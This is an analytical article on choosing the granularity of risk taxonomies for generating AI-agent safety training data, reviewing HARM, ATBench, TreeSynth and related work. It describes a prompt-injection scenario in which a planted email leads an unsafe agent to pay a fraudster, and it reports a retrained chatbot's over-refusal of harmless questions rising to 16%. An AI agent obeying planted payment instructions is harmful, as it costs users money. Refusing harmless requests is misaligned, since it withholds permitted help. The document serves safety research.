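# How finely to divide a risk taxonomy when generating safety training scenarios

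## How a risk taxonomy becomes training scenarios

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can send messages, edit files or move money on a user's behalf, so its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's bad answer. Developers train agents to avoid such mistakes by showing them examples of risky situations. Real examples are scarce and often private, so developers usually have another language model write the examples. They steer that model with a risk taxonomy, a tree of harm or failure categories that runs from broad areas such as fraud to narrow kinds such as fake invoices. Each row of the tree is a level, counted from the top, and the depth is the number of levels. A leaf is a category with no subcategories, and granularity is how narrow the leaves are.

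Published taxonomies vary widely in how finely they divide risks. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, generated training data for agents from 8 categories and 64 subcategories. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) divides risky requests to agents into 5 domains, 24 risks and 160 variants. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses 2,940 subcategories. The taxonomies differ partly because *AgentAlign* serves the agent itself, while the other two serve guard models (separate models that judge whether a request, answer or trajectory is safe). But there is also a trade-off. Broad categories tend to produce the same few tasks repeatedly, while very narrow ones overlap and leave few examples each.

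### From a category to a training example

A risk taxonomy for an assistant that reads and sends a company's email and can pay its bills might have financial harm as a broad area at the top. The next level down is payments that the user did not authorise, and the lowest level is payments to an account supplied by a fraudulent email.

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes the leaves of a taxonomy, its lowest-level categories, as the finest "actionable risk units" for generating test cases. A model that receives only "financial harm" has to invent the victim, the tool and the cause. "Unauthorised payments" specifies the tool but leaves the cause open. The user might be stealing from an employer, an email might contain a planted instruction, or the agent might misread a vague request to settle up with everyone. *JANUS* (2026) sorts its training examples by whether the risk originates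 with the user, the environment or the agent. Some systems keep such distinctions in separate lists and cross them, then use each combination, called a cell, as they would a leaf.

A leaf is still only a phrase. The next step turns it into a scenario, meaning a task with its tools, setting and risk. Here is one:

An office manager asks the assistant to pay the week's three supplier invoices. The assistant can search the inbox, look up supplier records, send email and make payments. Two invoices match the records. The third comes with a message, apparently from the printing firm, containing new bank details and a five o'clock deadline for payment.

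The same leaf could yield a landlord with a new account, or a change of details buried in an attachment.

When an agent works through the scenario, or a model simulates one doing so, the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results is called a trajectory. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent trajectories for testing safety judges, builds each trajectory in stages. A planner model chooses the user's task, the tools, the steps and the point where the risk enters. Other components then write the opening request, the tool calls, the data that the tools return and the agent's replies. Each plan is used to make an unsafe version and a safe one. In the invoice scenario, the unsafe agent copies the new account number into the payment tool. The safe agent pays the two good invoices, notices that the third account differs from the supplier record, and asks the office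 manager before doing anything else.

An observer cannot tell the harmful version from the harmless one by the payment call alone. Paying the new account would be fine if the office manager had already phoned the printing firm and confirmed the change. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that harm depends on how the authority an action uses relates to the authority the user granted. A scenario therefore has to establish what the user allowed, because even the narrowest category name cannot provide that information.

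The last step turns the trajectory into a training example. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the safe trajectory. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the scenario itself and receives a score. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a guard model with a training pipeline built around it, uses both. It drops generated trajectories whose behaviour does not match their assigned categories, and it acts as the judge for the safety part of the reward. For scenarios with an attack planted in the environment, the reward is 0.5U + 0.25S + 0.25US, where U measures completion of the user's task and S measures safety.

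If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that pays the two good invoices and holds the third can earn the full 1. An agent that refuses to touch the inbox earns 0.25, and one that completes the user's task but also pays the fraudster earns 0.5. This weighting discourages over-refusal (refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one), but it also rewards paying the fraudster more than refusing, which someone training a payments assistant might not want. The leaf and the scenario are the same in all three cases, so what the agent learns depends on the scoring.

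### Generation categories and label categories

A category can have two uses in this process. A generation category goes into a prompt that a model uses to write an example. A person or model assigns a label category to a finished example. Developers often use the same taxonomy for both, but the two uses have different requirements.

Suppose the tree has a neighbouring leaf, "payments after a criminal takes over a genuine email thread", and some scenarios would fit either leaf. This hardly matters when generating scenarios, because the developer can delete the few near-duplicates that result. But when labelling them, somebody has to choose one leaf, and a wrong choice trains a guard model on the wrong label or puts a failure under the wrong category in a report. One project can therefore need different levels of detail for the two jobs. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses 2,940 subcategories for writing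 examples, 75 labels for the model to assign, and a final verdict of safe or unsafe.

### Why a broad prompt repeats itself

The argument for narrow generation categories is that language models repeat themselves when given the same prompt many times. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked a model for five exam questions 200 times, clearing the conversation after each request. The first 30 batches covered different topics. By batch 50 the same question structures had come back with small changes, and 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches nearly duplicated one from the first 50. Lingo and Chhajer attribute this to each call starting with a blank context, which leaves the model with no record of its earlier output, so it returns to whatever is most probable. The same test on ideas for sustainable packaging gave 4%. Because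 the rate varies so much by subject and neither subject resembles agent safety, a developer would have to measure it on safety tasks directly.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports repetition on a larger scale, both within and between models, across more than 70 models and 100 open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much that shows. The original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and much of the measured similarity came from the answers sharing a prompt. Some of the effect survived a stricter comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably raised the measured diversity, which is useful for anyone generating data, and a risk taxonomy is one systematic way to vary the prompt.

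A standard result in probability gives the size of the problem. Let p_i be the chance that one call produces idea i. The chance that a call misses idea i is 1 − p_i, and the chance that n independent calls all miss it is (1 − p_i)^n. Subtracting from 1 gives the chance that the idea turns up at least once, and adding over all ideas gives the expected number of distinct ideas after n draws:

E[distinct ideas] = Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

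*Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) gives this formula for balls that fall into boxes of unequal size, and it also holds for a finite number of boxes. The independence assumption suits calls that each start from a blank context, but not calls whose context includes the model's earlier output.

In an invented example, a broad prompt about unauthorised payments could lead to 1,000 different ideas. Ten common ideas share 90% of the probability equally, so each has a 9% chance per call. The other 990 share the remaining 10%, or about 0.01% each. After 100 calls, the developer can expect about 20 distinct ideas, made up of all ten common ones and about ten of the rest. After 1,000 calls, the expected number is about 105, so nearly 900 of the 1,000 tasks repeat an earlier idea. If all 1,000 ideas were equally likely, 1,000 calls would produce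 about 632 distinct ideas.

Splitting the prompt may or may not help. Suppose the developer divides the same 1,000 draws equally among ten narrower prompts, and each prompt limits the model to the ideas in its own leaf without changing their relative odds. If every leaf contains one favourite and 99 rare ideas, the favourite takes 90% of the draws in its leaf, and the total is again about 105 distinct ideas. If one leaf holds all ten favourites and the other nine hold 110 rare ideas each, the total rises to about 603. Both splits have ten leaves, so the whole gain comes from where the boundaries fall. Dividing unauthorised payments by currency would probably produce the same fake invoice in pounds, euros and dollars. Dividing them by how the request reaches the agent is more likely to help. A narrower prompt may also even out the odds inside a leaf, which could raise the total wherever the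 boundaries fall, but that depends on the model and can't be predicted from the taxonomy alone.

### What narrow leaves cost

The drawback of finer division is easiest to see with a fixed budget. Suppose a developer can generate 12,000 trajectories and builds a tree with 8 top categories and 5 children under every node.

| Depth | Leaves | Trajectories per leaf | Pairs of leaves | Pairs under the same parent |
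|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,500 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 40 | 300 | 780 | 80 |
| 3 | 200 | 60 | 19,900 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 12 | 499,500 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2.4 | 12,497,500 | 10,000 |

The invented tree has 200 categories at its third level, close to the 160 in *SingGuard-NSFA*. Below that level, the number of examples per leaf falls quickly. Suppose a developer uses a leaf's trajectories to measure an agent's failure rate, the share of test cases in which it behaves unsafely by the study's own definition, and the true rate is 20%. With 1,500 trajectories, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. With 60 it is about 5, and with 12 it is nearly 12, which is too large to tell a bad leaf from an ordinary one. At 2.4 trajectories per leaf, the developer has barely any to train on, let alone to set aside for testing.

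A larger budget can pay for more trajectories per leaf, up to a point. Keeping 60 trajectories in each of 5,000 leaves would take 300,000 trajectories. *HaloGuard 1.0* averages about 430 records per subcategory, counting translations and other reworked copies, but each record is a single prompt. A trajectory in *ATBench* averages nine turns and almost 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so a taxonomy depth that is affordable for prompts may be too expensive for agents.

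A finer taxonomy is harder to label because it has more pairs of leaves that a labeller could confuse. Over the first three levels, the total number of pairs rises from 28 to 780 to 19,900, while the number of pairs under the same parent rises from 28 to 80 to 400. The number that labellers might realistically confuse lies somewhere between these counts. Many pairs in different branches are easy to tell apart, such as a fake invoice and a leaked medical record, but others are very similar. For example, an email with a planted instruction could sit under fraud or under security.

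Five reviewers checked all 1,000 trajectories in *ATBench* before release. They changed the safe or unsafe verdict on 5 of them and made 165 corrections to the narrower labels, affecting about a quarter of the unsafe trajectories. Three other annotators then labelled 50 unsafe trajectories from scratch. They matched the audited label 84.7% of the time for both the source of the risk (8 categories) and the resulting harm (10 categories), but 67.3% of the time for the way the agent failed (14 categories). Li and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to categories with similar meanings. Agreement was no lower with 10 categories than with 8, which fits their explanation, but three lists are too few to separate the effect of similar meanings from the effect of having more categories.

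### Variety, failures found and trained behaviour

People argue for a deeper taxonomy because it might make the data more varied, lead testers to failures they would otherwise miss, or make the trained agent behave better. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for another, and much of the confusion about granularity comes from conflating them.

Variety is the easiest to measure because it requires only the data. However, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites earlier findings that automatic diversity scores track surface wording and reflect differences in meaning poorly. A hundred fake invoices that differ only in company name could score well. Even a sound measure of variety would not show whether the data is useful for training, which is why *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) evaluates the two separately.

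A narrow leaf of the taxonomy can help testers find failures in an existing agent. For example, it might lead someone to test a hijacked email thread and find that the assistant makes the payment it requests. Any comparison of narrow and broad categories should account for the number of tests, since 5,000 narrow tests will probably turn up more kinds of failure than 500 broad ones simply because there are more of them. Finding a failure also doesn't show whether training on that leaf would remove it, or whether training on the broader category would have removed it anyway.

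Measuring behaviour after training requires training a model, and the results can look more relevant to the choice of taxonomy depth than they are. *AgentDoG 1.5* fine-tuned a small model on filtered safety trajectories and ordinary tool-use data, which cut its harm score on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to agents, from 57.5% to 20.3%. With unfiltered safety data, the score was 31.9%. Both runs used the same taxonomy, so the difference between them comes from the filter and not from the taxonomy's depth.

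Although its harm score fell, the same model also became much worse at ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, another agent test, its success rate on them dropped from 49.4% to 6.1%. Fine-tuning on the ordinary tool-use data alone had already lowered it to 25.0%, so the safety data accounts for only part of the loss. Li and Zhao take this sort of damage as a sign that training cannot make an agent's actions safe at all. That seems too strong given the fall in harm, but even varied training data is inadequate if it makes an assistant stop paying genuine invoices.

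An ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes, would provide evidence about how deep the tree should be. A developer would generate equal numbers of trajectories from a shallow and a deep version of one tree, train a copy of the same model on each set, and test both copies on scenarios that came from neither version, including harmless requests to pay a supplier who really has changed banks.

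## HARM: test questions from 2,255 narrow descriptions of harm

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), or HARM, describes an early example of a risk taxonomy with very narrow categories. Zhang and colleagues used its 2,255 narrowest categories to write about 128,000 questions for red teaming, the practice of provoking a model into harmful answers so that developers can correct it. They then retrained one chatbot on its own failures. The models are now old. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo produced the material, and the chatbots tested were small ones from around 2023, such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. These chatbots only answered questions, and Zhang and colleagues list agents that use tools among the things their method does not cover.

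### Four levels, mostly written by GPT-4

The tree divides 8 broad areas into 71 axes, then 274 buckets, then 2,255 descriptors. Each descriptor is a word or short phrase from which a model writes questions. One path runs from crime and illegality to cyber crimes, then intellectual property, then unlawful downloads. Another runs from privacy to online tracking, then data brokers, then reselling data.

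The pattern came from HolisticBias, a dataset of nearly 600 terms for groups of people on 13 axes such as age and ability. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, assembled it with help from experts and from people the terms describe. Zhang and colleagues reused that tree for their bias area. For the other seven areas, they had GPT-4 draft similar trees, which they refined over several rounds, so roughly three quarters of the descriptors (1,693 of 2,255) were produced with GPT-4.

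This method may suit bias better than other risks. A new term for a group, such as "Gen-Z", leads to questions about different people, while a newly worded harm may only rename one already on the list. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 was very good at listing similar concepts within a topic, which fills a tree quickly, but some of the additions will be near-synonyms.

Every branch has the same depth, yet the leaves are not equally narrow:

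| Area | Axes | Buckets | Descriptors | Questions | Questions per descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 78 | 562 | 18,391 | 33 |
| Crime and illegality | 10 | 35 | 409 | 15,502 | 38 |
| Environmental and social ethics | 8 | 30 | 235 | 11,098 | 47 |
| Harm and safety | 2 | 6 | 165 | 18,940 | 115 |
| Misinformation | 16 | 50 | 193 | 13,775 | 71 |
| Privacy | 5 | 17 | 163 | 16,376 | 100 |
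| Unethical behaviour | 12 | 31 | 186 | 21,894 | 118 |
| High-stakes professional advice | 6 | 27 | 342 | 12,790 | 37 |
| Total | 71 | 274 | 2,255 | 128,766 | 57 |

A bucket holds about 28 descriptors in harm and safety but only about 4 in misinformation, so even within one taxonomy, a category's level doesn't reliably indicate how narrow it is.

### Spreading the questions evenly

The sampling procedure works on one area at a time. It first searches a public collection of human-written red-team questions for any that contain a descriptor's words. If none match, GPT-4 writes some. These questions become the first examples. The procedure then repeatedly prompts GPT-3.5-turbo to write new questions, giving it a few examples and several descriptors, each with its axis and bucket. The template for role-play questions about crime includes ten hints and requests ten questions. Between calls, the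 procedure adjusts the odds of drawing each descriptor based on how many questions it already has, so that the totals come out even.

HARM specifies the descriptor instead of letting the model choose it, so a few descriptors can't dominate as they did in the invented payment example. The model can still repeat itself within a descriptor, and each descriptor has to yield 57 questions on average. To vary the questions, Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts for six styles: a direct question, an implicit hint at a risky situation, a realistic story, a role play, a false premise and a dilemma. If every style were combined with every descriptor, there would be 13,530 combinations with nine or ten questions each.

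The procedure adds every new question to the pool of examples, so later calls can include earlier output. This might reduce variety by leading the model to repeat its own phrasing.

The procedure also spreads questions evenly only within each area. Bias gets 33 questions per descriptor and unethical behaviour gets 118, because the number of questions in an area depends little on how many descriptors it contains. To cover all 2,255 descriptors equally, a developer would have to run the procedure on the whole tree at once, and a quarter of the questions would then be about bias.

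Zhang and colleagues tested six chatbots on an even sample of 24,250 questions. They had GPT-3.5-turbo grade the answers from 1 to 5, then reported the results by area, rescaled to percentages. Zephyr-7B-beta, a chatbot built on Mistral-7B, scored 84% on bias and 66% on crime. Scores for single descriptors would have been mostly noise, since each descriptor had only about 11 questions.

### The self-harm comparison

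Zhang and colleagues argue that narrow leaves bring in rarer harms, and they test this by comparing HARM with BeaverTails (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a large collection of questions and answers. BeaverTails has 14 harm categories and no subcategories. Twelve of the 14 also appear in HARM's top three levels, and the other two are similar to categories there. Any advantage HARM has in coverage must therefore come mainly from within the categories.

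HARM uses self-harm to compare its coverage with that of BeaverTails. It assigned all 148 BeaverTails self-harm prompts to its own descriptors by keyword matching and a manual check. Most fell under a few descriptors, notably suicide, and very few involved emotional harm. HARM has 89 self-harm descriptors in three groups (physical harm, emotional harm and risky behaviours), with about 10,000 questions spread evenly over them, or roughly 112 each.

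The difference in size accounts for part of this result, because 148 prompts can't cover a long list as thoroughly as 10,000 can. If each of the 148 prompts had landed on one of the 89 descriptors at random, with equal chances, they would have covered about 72 descriptors (89 × [1 − (88/89)^148], using the formula for distinct ideas) and left about 17 empty. The actual prompts bunched in a few descriptors, so the clustering is real, even though comparing 148 prompts with 10,000 exaggerates it.

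The choice of list also favours HARM. The model wrote HARM's questions from the descriptors on this list, and each question keeps its descriptor as a label. The BeaverTails prompts were written without the list and matched to it afterwards. Almost any dataset would look well spread on the list that generated it. The list also has near-duplicates, including "hopelessness" and "overwhelming feelings of hopelessness", "self-sabotage" and "engaging in self-sabotage", and three versions of isolation. If a labeller puts every prompt about isolation under one of the three, the other two look like gaps in BeaverTails. When the list is used to generate questions, the three entries give isolation three times the weight of a harm that appears once.

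The way Ji and colleagues labelled their data may partly explain the missing emotional harm. They define self-harm to include emotional harm, but their short guidance for annotators lists only suicide, self-mutilation and thinking of taking drugs. Annotators also judged each question together with its answer. If someone wrote that they felt worthless and the model replied sensibly, the pair would count as safe and get no self-harm label. BeaverTails could therefore contain many such prompts outside the 148.

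BeaverTails drew many of its prompts from the same public red-team collection that supplied HARM's first examples. This counts in HARM's favour, because its extra topics then probably come from the tree and the models that wrote from it rather than from a richer source of human questions. A fairer check would draw 148 questions from HARM's 10,000 and ask people to sort both sets into a third list of harms without knowing which set each question came from.

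Even a fair check would not show whether the extra topics matter for safety. Sampling topics evenly gives "chronic indecision" about as many questions as "suicide", but it is hard to think of 112 ways a chatbot could do serious harm by answering an indecisive person.

### Retraining Zephyr-7B on its failures

Zhang and colleagues chose to retrain Zephyr-7B-beta because it was helpful but not very safe. Its answers to 3,808 questions, about 16% of the sample, had scored below 3 out of 5. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write a better answer to each of these questions, with instructions to refuse risky requests clearly, explain why and suggest a safe alternative where possible. They then paired each new answer with the one it replaced and mixed these pairs with the roughly 62,000 from Zephyr's original training. Finally, they repeated the direct preference optimisation stage of that training, which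 makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other.

The retrained model looked much safer than the original on prompts from outside HARM. The average safety score rose from −3.4 to 11.1 on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, and from 3.0 to 9.2 on 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails. The retrained model's answer scored higher on almost 90% of the AdvBench prompts and 80.5% of the BeaverTails prompts.

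These scores have no natural unit, so they can't be converted into a failure rate. They come from a reward model (a model that scores answers) that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, partly on GPT-3.5-turbo's ratings of chatbots' answers to HARM questions. The researchers had used the same ratings to identify Zephyr's failures, so the reward model and the safety training data both draw on GPT-3.5-turbo's judgement of what a safe answer looks like. The gain is probably not an artefact of the reward model, because it is large and appears on other people's prompts, but a human count of harmful answers before and after training would have been better evidence.

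### More refusals of harmless questions

The retrained model also refused more harmless questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Zephyr-7B-beta refused 7 of them (2.8%) before retraining and 40 (16.0%) afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues report that the rate of exaggerated safety responses to safe requests rose to 16.0%, which contradicts the claim in their introduction that the safety improvement "does not lead to exaggerated safety responses". They defend the increase by noting that 16.0% is well below the 26.8% for the largest Llama 2 chatbot and comparable to the 13.2% for GPT-4.

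The comparison with GPT-4 is uncertain because both figures come from string matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". When Röttger and colleagues read GPT-4's answers, they found full refusals in 6.4% of cases and partial ones in another 2%. String matching had wrongly counted at least one answer as a refusal, an expression of sympathy about a dead hamster. For the four other set-ups they tested, string matching gave the same rate as reading by hand or a lower one, so the true figure for the retrained Zephyr could lie on either side of 16%. Zephyr learned from GPT-3.5-turbo's answers and may have picked up apologetic openings along with the refusals. But the count rose by 33 questions on an unchanged test, and the claim would hold only if stock phrases accounted for nearly all of them.

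Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words such as "kill" and misses what the request means. They suggest that training on contrasting examples may help. HARM's added pairs were not designed to provide this contrast, because each question was included for having drawn an unsafe answer. A developer could use the same leaves to write similar but harmless questions, for example by pairing a question about unlawful downloads with one about lawful downloads. Without such questions, a finer tree of harms may simply train the model to refuse requests based on a wider range of words.

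### Why the gain cannot be credited to depth

The retraining changed several things at once. The 3,808 pairs gave Zephyr more safety data, better answers from another model and practice on its known failures. A chatbot that started out weak on safety might have improved just as much from 3,808 questions that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the eight area names alone. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the same amount of data from a coarser tree, so their result supports retraining on failures and leaves the value of the lower levels unknown. (NodeSyn, a later system, does compare two levels with three.)

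The missing experiment would have been fairly simple to set up. HARM's prompts already contain an axis, a bucket and a descriptor, so deleting the descriptor, or both the descriptor and the bucket, gives a coarser version of the same taxonomy. The difficult decision is whether to give each version the same number of questions or the same number of training pairs. A developer with a fixed generation budget needs the comparison with equal questions, but if each version produces 24,250, the finest one may do better because it finds more failures and so has more pairs to train on. Using 3,808 pairs from each version removes that advantage and tests whether training on varied failures improves the model's behaviour more than training on repetitive ones.

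## TreeSynth and Dynamic Context Evolution: two ways to avoid repeated tasks

HARM's descriptors were narrow, but the model could still repeat itself within each one. To reduce this repetition, a developer could divide the descriptors further, or keep them and show the model what it has already written. *TREESYNTH* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps dividing, with a language model choosing every split. Lingo and Chhajer propose Dynamic Context Evolution to address the repetition they measured. It uses a memory of earlier output instead of a fixed tree. Neither team tested its method on agent safety.

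### How TreeSynth builds a tree

TreeSynth starts from a description of the data that a developer wants, such as grade-school mathematics problems. That description is the root of the tree. At the root, and then at every node below it, TreeSynth takes the same steps:

1. A language model writes ten sample items that fit the node's description and differ from each other as much as possible.
2. A model reads the ten items and picks exactly one dimension that separates them, such as the type of number in the problem. It sorts each item under one value of that dimension, say integers or fractions.
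3. A model completes the list of values, since ten items may not include them all. Here it might add decimals and percentages.
4. Each value becomes a child node, and the process moves down a level. It stops at a depth that the developer fixed in advance.

The model then writes the training items for each leaf, given the original description and every value on the path from the root to that leaf.

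Some dimensions have too many values for each to get its own child. Dividing mathematics problems by the numbers in them, for example, would produce endless trivial children. When a dimension has more than ten values, TreeSynth creates a single child that holds the whole list and draws a value from it at random whenever one is needed. The items still vary along that dimension, but the tree doesn't get wider.

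For payments that the user did not authorise, the ten sample scenarios might differ mainly in how the request reaches the agent (by email, attachment or chat message). Completing the list might add a calendar invitation and a note in the supplier database. The next split under "email" could be by who the sender claims to be. The company's line of business has dozens of possible values, so it would go into a sampling node. Currencies and company names would too, if a developer wanted to include them.

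HARM's lower levels list ever narrower kinds of harm, whereas TreeSynth can switch to a new dimension at every node, and neighbouring nodes can divide along different ones. TreeSynth picks each dimension after looking at examples, so it may find useful boundaries, such as the route of a request. But the examples come from a model that tends to repeat the same kinds of scenario. If all ten sample scenarios are fake invoices, the model may pick a dimension that only separates fake invoices from each other.

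Wang and colleagues argue that their method guarantees variety and full coverage because the leaves can't overlap and together cover the whole subject. The prompts ask for both properties, but the model may still write an incomplete list. Leaves that don't overlap can also contain the same task, as when fake invoices are divided by currency. Wang and colleagues also removed items with heavily overlapping wording from their coding data, which is a sensible precaution with any tree.

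Wang and colleagues set the depth to 4 for mathematics and coding, and to 3 for SimpleToM, a test of reasoning about what the people in short stories know. Each node had at most ten listed values and each leaf received ten items, so a four-level tree could have at most 10,000 leaves and 100,000 items. They report selecting 100,000 items, which would require a completely full tree, but a single sampling node makes the tree smaller than that. The published settings probably omit a detail, perhaps that sampling nodes supply more than ten items each.

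### Results on mathematics and coding

The simplest baseline was temperature sampling. GPT-4o received the same task description without the tree, and a temperature of 0.7 made its word choice somewhat random. GPT-4o also wrote the TreeSynth questions and all the answers. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, on equal amounts of each kind of data.

| Test | Accuracy, temperature sampling | Accuracy, TreeSynth | Similarity, temperature sampling | Similarity, TreeSynth |
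|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.89% | 66.72% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.28% | 30.34% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 45.73% | 50.00% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| MBPP (coding) | 44.8% | 50.8% | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Wang and colleagues measured similarity by turning each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the cosine similarity between items. A lower average means more varied data. The two coding tests share a training set, so they have the same similarity scores.

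An extra 12 percentage points on GSM8K from the same amount of data is a large gain, and it came with very few problems per leaf. The training subsets were the same size as the human-written training sets, about 7,500 problems each for GSM8K and MATH. If a tree had around 10,000 leaves, the average leaf contributed less than one problem. So few examples per category would make a set of label categories unusable, but they do no harm here because the leaves are used only to generate problems.

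However, the experiment compares a four-level tree with no tree, and none of the main experiments varies the depth, so a one-level tree with ten values might have produced most of the gain. Variety is also less risky in mathematics than in safety training. Practising odd problems is unlikely to make a model worse at ordinary ones, but practising refusals of odd requests may lead it to refuse harmless ones.

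It is also unclear how much of the gain came from variety. The human-written MATH training set was far more varied than the temperature-sampled data (similarity scores of 0.16 and 0.29), but Llama scored about 5 points lower after training on it, at 19.48%. GPT-4o's worked answers may have been easier to learn from. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5 7B, which scored 80.49% on HumanEval whether its training data came from temperature sampling (similarity 0.32), TreeSynth (0.19) or Evol-Instruct (0.25), a method that rewrites existing items to make them harder or different.

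The conference version from Wang and colleagues also uses open models to write questions. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the GSM8K questions, TreeSynth's were no more varied than those from Persona Hub, which varies the prompt by describing different people (average similarity was 0.36 for TreeSynth and 0.35 for Persona Hub). Yet Llama-3.1 8B reached 69.45% with TreeSynth and 61.41% with Persona Hub. Either average similarity doesn't capture the kind of variety that matters, or the tree improves something else, such as the difficulty of the problems. A developer who chose a taxonomy's depth by similarity score alone would have missed this difference.

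### Keeping track of earlier output

Dynamic Context Evolution still starts a new conversation for each batch of five ideas, but the system around the model carries information from one batch to the next in three ways.

The model estimates the probability that another model would have come up with each idea, and the system discards any idea at 0.10 or above. In the packaging experiments, it would discard a smart water bottle rated 0.45 but keep a shipping container, rated 0.03, made of compressed farm waste that breaks down into fertiliser. Lingo and Chhajer treat these estimates as a usable ranking from obvious to unusual, not as accurate probabilities.

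The system also stores an embedding of every accepted idea. It rejects a new idea whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with any stored one. This catches duplicates that share no words, such as "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel."

Finally, the system rewrites the prompt before each batch. The new prompt lists ideas to avoid (the ten most recent and five from the most crowded parts of the collection) and shows how many ideas each category has so far. It also includes one of four instructions, used in rotation: fill the emptiest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from an unrelated industry, or work under an extreme constraint such as zero cost. The system explores widely for the first 40% of batches, then concentrates on gaps.

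Lingo and Chhajer compared the full system with plain repeated prompting and with five partial versions, each over 200 batches. Their main measure is the collapse rate, the share of ideas in the last 50 batches that nearly duplicate one from the first 50. Plain prompting averaged 5.6% and the full system 0.0%, over two or three runs per method. They report a cost of about $0.50 per 1,000 candidate ideas.

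Any version of the system with the duplicate filter should have a collapse rate of zero, however narrow its ideas. The collapse rate counts two ideas as near-duplicates when their similarity exceeds 0.85, and the filter has already rejected every idea above that threshold. Lingo and Chhajer also checked their results with a second embedding model, which is better evidence because the filter had not used that model. When they grouped the ideas into clusters, the full system produced 17 or 18 clusters in every run, while plain prompting produced anywhere from 2 to 17. The main benefit may be reliability, since a lucky run of plain prompting did about as well.

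Their other measure, effective diversity volume, scores a batch of n accepted ideas as

EDV = (1/n) Σ_i (1 − P_i) × min_j [1 − cos(e_i, e_j)]

where P_i is the model's guess at how likely another model is to produce idea i, e_i is the idea's embedding, and j runs over the ideas already in memory. An idea scores well only if it is both unusual and far from its nearest neighbour. On packaging, the last batch under plain prompting kept 32.7% of the first batch's score, and the full system kept 28.7%. Lingo and Chhajer explain that plain prompting starts from a lower score, so it can keep a larger share and still end up less varied. That is reasonable, but it makes the ratio a poor way to compare methods. The filter also holds P_i below 0.10 for the full system, so the first factor always exceeds 0.9, whatever the ideas are like.

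### Variety without more levels

Rejecting duplicates takes far more calls than steering the model away from them. In the invented payment example, where ten common ideas crowd out 990 rare ones, a duplicate filter keeps the 105 or so distinct ideas from a thousand calls and discards the other 895. The filter avoids training on repeats but doesn't help the model produce new ideas. By the formula for distinct ideas, reaching 500 would take about 6,800 calls.

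If the prompt instead forbids the ten common ideas, and the model avoids them all, a thousand calls produce about 630 of the rare ideas. That is slightly more than the 603 from the better of the two ten-way splits, and it needs no extra level. A real model won't do this well, because it would probably start repeating some of the remaining ideas, which is a reason to keep updating the list. But a developer whose only problem is repetition should probably try this before adding hundreds of leaves.

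But a memory contains only what the model has already produced. Dynamic Context Evolution directs the model towards sparse categories, but the model makes up the category names as it labels its own ideas, so a category exists only after the model has produced an idea for it. If no batch produces a scenario in which a criminal takes over a genuine email thread, the system can't detect the omission. A taxonomy with a leaf for that scenario will at least prompt the model for it.

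Named categories also let a developer decide in advance how many scenarios each risk should get, and write the scenarios for different leaves in parallel. With a memory, the coverage depends on which ideas the model happens to produce, and batches must run one after another if each is to use the full record.

A tree can also rebalance a dataset that came from another source. Wang and colleagues use TreeSynth to sort the existing items into leaves, thin out the crowded leaves and write new items for the sparse ones. On SimpleToM, this raised Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy from 78.9% with temperature-sampled data to 86.8%. Because the rebalanced dataset also contained new TreeSynth items, the gain can't be attributed to better balance alone. A memory that only accepts or rejects new ideas could not have rebalanced the existing data this way.

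The duplicate filter could also reject useful safety scenarios. In the invoice scenario, the agent should hold the payment, but if one added line says that the office manager has confirmed the new bank details, it should pay. A 0.85 threshold could easily reject the version with that line, even though the contrast between the two versions might prevent over-refusal. A developer could avoid this by checking each scenario idea against the memory once, then writing the safe and unsafe versions together.

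The filter for obvious ideas needs similar care because it can remove scenarios the assistant is likely to face. Fake invoices are obvious because they are common, and a payments assistant will probably encounter far more of them than any exotic fraud. A training set without them would be of little use despite its variety.

### Testing depth and prompt variation separately

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing depth itself. Its system, Simula, builds a separate taxonomy for each thing that should vary. For stories about cats, it might build one for the type of cat, one for the form of the story and one for the intended reader. Simula samples a node from each taxonomy and has a model turn the combination into an item.

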